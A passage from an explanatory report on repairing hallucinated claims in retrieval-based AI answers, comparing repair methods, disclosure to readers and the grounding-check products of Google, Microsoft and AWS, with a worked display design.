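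All three judges ranked deletion best, source replacement second and rewriting worst, though the small gap between the last two under Llama could be due to chance. The size of the benefit varied widely by judge. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen but by only 4 according to Gemma.

None of the judges reliably measures the true rate. Of the 176 answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found no error, Qwen accepted 26% before any repair, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%. The annotators missed many errors, so some of those rejections were right, but a judge that rejects nearly everything can't measure an improvement. Qwen is also the model that checked the claims and approved the rewrites, so as a judge it would tend to miss the errors it missed the first time.

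The measure also favours deletion. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a method that deleted the whole answer would get a perfect score. An answer with five errors counts as faulty until all five are gone, so fixing four doesn't improve the score. Nobody asked people whether the repaired answers were still useful or readable.

Results also varied by task. When Qwen checked the answers, deletion lowered the share found faulty by about 48 percentage points for summaries and for answers to questions, but by 34 points for descriptions written from business records, which made up 63% of the sample. Rewriting kept 90% of the text in summaries and 77% in those descriptions. Someone who runs a summarising tool could therefore expect deletion to reduce faulty answers more, and rewriting to keep more text, than the overall figures suggest.

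### Repairs to answers with nothing wrong

The program also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had labelled clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. Clean answers kept only 75% of their text with deletion, compared with 90% with rewriting.

Some of these edits may have removed real errors that the annotators missed. But the claim checker more likely caused most of them, since only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped a marked error. The first detector limited the damage by letting 1,581 other clean answers through unedited, so the program changed about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set. The first detector also let through 203 faulty answers, which were not repaired.

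The same checker would do more harm in a system with few errors. If 2% of claims were mismatched, deleting every claim the checker flagged would remove about 16 sound claims for each mismatch.

### When to tell the reader about a repair

Microsoft's guide *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection* leaves developers of AI agents to choose between applying a correction silently, sending the answer to a person for review and blocking it. Some evidence supports silent correction, because Do and Geyer's participants trusted text more when its errors had been removed, but the labels in that experiment were perfectly accurate. Readers can overrule a mistaken warning by checking the passage, but they can't overrule an edit they don't know about.

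A repair can also introduce a new error. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, which documents a service that checks answers against sources, gives an example in which a customer asks for the current interest rate. The model answers 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This fixes the number but drops the date, so a customer who asks in 2026 gets the July 2024 rate as the current one. A check for new numbers and names would miss this error, since 4.5% is in the source.

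Silently repairing minor details in a draft the reader hasn't seen is reasonable if the operator has measured, on its own answers, that such edits are nearly always right. Another of Microsoft's examples changes a product's version from 2.1 to 2.2. If the company's release notes are the only authority and code can match the product's name, the reader has little to decide. Cutting an unsupported aside is also fairly safe. A reader who asked when the Harlow Bridge reopened would lose nothing important if the draft dropped "led by engineer Maria Holt".

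The system should tell the reader about a repair in these cases:

- The edit changes the answer to the question. If the user asked who led the repairs, the system should state that the documents do not include a name, instead of quietly leaving the engineer out.
- A wrong edit could do harm, as with a dose, a price or a legal deadline.
- The deletion leaves a gap, such as a missing step in a set of instructions.
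- The sources disagree, so any single correction would hide one of them.
- The reader has already seen the original text and may have copied it or acted on it.

The operator should keep the original wording, the edited wording and the source passage used for each change, regardless of what the reader sees. Without these records, the repairs could hide a failing search program for months. A person can also review a sample of the records to estimate how many edits were wrong.

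### Withholding the whole answer

Some services withhold a doubtful answer. Amazon Web Services' *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that gives each answer a grounding score from 0 to 1. If the score is below the developer's threshold, the filter blocks the answer and displays a prepared message. The developer can also set the filter to report the score without blocking the answer.

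The filter comes in two versions. The default version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The council's correct figure of £2.8 million would therefore lower the Harlow Bridge answer's score. The newer version can handle answers that involve reasoning. AWS suggests that developers start with a threshold of 0.7 for such answers and test it on their own data.

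A single score for a whole answer doesn't separate supported claims from unsupported ones. Three of the five claims about the bridge match the source, and a reader who got only the prepared message would lose all three. Blocking makes more sense when the unsupported claim is the entire answer, or when an error could injure someone and no person will review the answer.

When an answer fails verification, a system can search again. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, recommends in its developer documentation widening the search and retrying once, then plainly declining to answer if the second attempt also fails.

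Blocking also makes the reader wait. Many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, and a check that needs the full text can't finish until the reader has seen most of it. AWS says its filter can mark a streamed answer as irrelevant only after the whole answer has reached the user.

### How current products show mismatches

Google offered Gemini users a warning display called double-check. When a user pressed a button under an answer, Google Search looked for related content, and Gemini coloured the statements. According to an older Google help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, green meant that Search had found content "likely similar" to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content that was likely different, or nothing relevant.

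In the Harlow Bridge answer, the wrong date and the engineer's name could both have turned orange. A reader would have had to click each one to learn that a source contradicted the date while the name was merely missing. Unmarked text could be either a statement that Search had too little information to assess or one that wasn't a factual claim. The feature also compared answers with the web, not with the text Gemini had used to write them, so it could miss a mismatch between an answer and an uploaded file.

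Google seems to have dropped Gemini's double-check feature. The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a Sources button that opens a panel of links. A 2026 index of Google's help articles still had "double-check responses" in the page's title, so the change is probably recent. Users now have to compare the answer with the linked sources themselves.

The other products in this group are mainly tools for developers, who decide what their readers see. Microsoft announced automatic correction in a September 2024 blog post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*. It still lists detection and correction as features of its safety product, now called Foundry Safety, though the documentation still labels correction a preview. A fast mode returns only a verdict, and a slower one explains why it flagged each passage. The service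 can return a short stretch of text, such as "12/hour" in Microsoft's 2024 *Quickstart*. All four of Microsoft's worked examples of correction involve a detail that the source contradicts. None shows what happens when the source has no replacement for a detail, as with Maria Holt.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service for developers that returns a support score and attaches citations only to sentences that the source fully supports. In one example, a sentence saying that *Titanic* "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only Winslet is right. The service responds in under half a second, which is fast enough to check a short answer before displaying it.

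An earlier Chinese version of that page, Google Cloud's *使用 RAG 檢查接地*, also described an experimental "anti-citation", a link to a passage that contradicts a sentence. The current English page doesn't mention it. In the *Titanic* example, the anti-citation linked to a passage that names Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as stars. Strictly, that passage doesn't contradict the claim about Pitt, because a film can have a third star. This is a good reason to show readers the passage, so they can judge how strong the contradiction is.

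AWS makes a similar distinction in another product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares answers with a policy that the developer has turned into logical rules. Its results include "invalid", which means AWS found the claims false under the policy, and "satisfiable", which means they could be true or false. The checks never block an answer. AWS leaves it to the developer's program to display the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

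| Product | Smallest unit | Separate labels for contradicted and absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini double-check (apparently withdrawn) | Statement | No | Colours and links |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | Stretch of text | No | A verdict, reasons or corrected text |
| Google Cloud grounding check | Sentence | Not in the current version | Scores and citations |
| AWS contextual grounding check | Whole answer | No | A score, with or without blocking |
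| AWS Automated Reasoning checks | Claim | Yes, against a policy | Findings for the developer's program |
| Contextual AI groundedness scores | Stretch of text | None described | Marks, with scores on hover |

The last row comes from Contextual AI's *Groundedness scoring of model responses now Generally Available*, an announcement by a company that builds RAG systems. Its interface makes unsupported text look different and displays a score when the user hovers over it. Developers can also use the scores to hide claims or add caveats. The hover design keeps the page tidy, but it doesn't suit touchscreens, and a score gives the reader nothing to compare with the claim.

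### Different words for contradicted and absent claims

A single label such as "unverified" would hide the difference between the two mismatches in the Harlow Bridge answer. The reader can check the date against a quoted passage, but the name may well be right, and the only useful step is to look somewhere else. A display can therefore have a separate template for each result:

| Result of the check | Wording | What the reader can do |
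|---|---|---|
| A passage conflicts with the claim | Source: "reopened on 14 March 2024" | Compare the two dates |
| No evidence in any retrieved document | Not found in the retrieved documents | Look elsewhere |
| No evidence in the passages checked | Not found in the three passages checked | Ask for a full check |
| Documents disagree | 2021 page: 7.5 tonnes. March 2024 page: 18 tonnes | Weigh the dates and publishers |
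| Weak evidence about a serious detail | Check this dose against the guideline | Open the guideline |

None of these notes contains the words "wrong", "false" or "hallucination", because the source itself may be mistaken, or the detector may have matched the claim to a passage about something else. A quotation from the source is still accurate in both cases, provided a program has confirmed that it appears there.

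Short notes work best if they contain the detail that differs. "This date may be inaccurate" is about as long as the quotation in the first row, but it makes the reader find the right date. The quotation should include enough words to show what the date refers to, because "14 March 2024" on its own could be the day the council published the page.

A warning can be sensibly worded and still not help. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a design guide that uses Gemini's double-check as a good example, cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

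### The Harlow Bridge answer on the screen

Suppose that the user asked about the reopening of the bridge and that the answer appeared on the screen as the model wrote it. A few seconds later the check finishes, and the reader sees this:

> The bridge reopened on **14 May 2024** [Source: "reopened on 14 March 2024"] after £4.2 million of repairs by Denby Civil, led by engineer **Maria Holt** [Not found in the retrieved documents]. The council paid £2.8 million.
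>
> 5 claims checked: 3 match the source, 1 conflicts with it and 1 was not found. *Show details*

The bold type represents underlining, which is solid under the date and dotted under the name. Only the faulty details are underlined, so the marks give readers no reason to doubt the cost or the contractor.

The system doesn't silently change the date, because the date answers the question and the reader may already have seen it. The reader might also have information that the detector lacks, for example that there were two reopenings. It would be reasonable to go further and display "14 March 2024" with the note "Corrected to match the source". That would protect people who skip notes, and the system would no longer point out its own mistake without fixing it. This would be the better design once the operator has shown that its date corrections are nearly always right, but both dates should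 be visible until then.

The system keeps the engineer's name because she may have led the repairs. If it had held the answer back until the check was finished, it could have cut the phrase, since the reader didn't ask about her. But the name is already on the screen, and removing it without explanation would be confusing and wouldn't help someone who had already copied it into an email. The note is worth including because crediting or blaming the wrong person for a public project could matter.

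The council's £2.8 million figure has no mark because the source supports it. A note such as "calculated from the source" would look like a third warning next to the other two. Some readers will look for the figure in the source and not find it, so the calculation should be easy to reach.

A click or tap opens the rest:

| The reader opens | What appears |
|---|---|
| The note on the date | The full source sentence with its neighbours, the document's title, publisher and date, and a link |
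| The note on Maria Holt | The list of documents searched, and a button to search more widely |
| The figure of £2.8 million | 2/3 × £4.2 million = £2.8 million, with the two source sentences that contain the inputs |
| "Show details" | All five claims with their labels and evidence, including the calculation |

The note includes the conflicting words because many readers never open a source. The full sentence and the link are one step away because they matter mainly to readers who doubt the note. Scores and the detector's reasoning are not shown at all, because Irons and colleagues found that a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, and anyone can check the calculation using the two sentences behind it.

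Readers can see from the line under the answer that the unmarked claims were also checked. Do and colleagues' participants preferred answers with every phrase coloured, and the details view can satisfy that preference without covering the main text in marks. Inline notes would interrupt the reading too often in an answer of several pages, so they could go in the margin instead, with the most serious ones first.

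The program has to place the marks precisely. Google Cloud's service returns positions in bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, and "£" takes up two bytes in the usual encoding. If a program treated these positions as character counts, the pound sign earlier in the sentence would make it underline "aria Holt." instead of "Maria Holt".

Readers can understand the notes from their words alone, without colour. Yu and colleagues' illustration of RT4CHART uses red for contradicted claims, green for supported ones and yellow for absent ones, and many colour-blind readers would struggle to tell some of these apart. A designer can add colour to the Harlow Bridge display as long as nothing depends on it. Each note comes directly after the words it concerns, so screen-reading software reads the two together. The controls are buttons that respond to a tap or a key, and nothing appears only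 when the pointer hovers over it. If the reader prints the answer or pastes it into an email as plain text, the underlining disappears but the bracketed notes remain.
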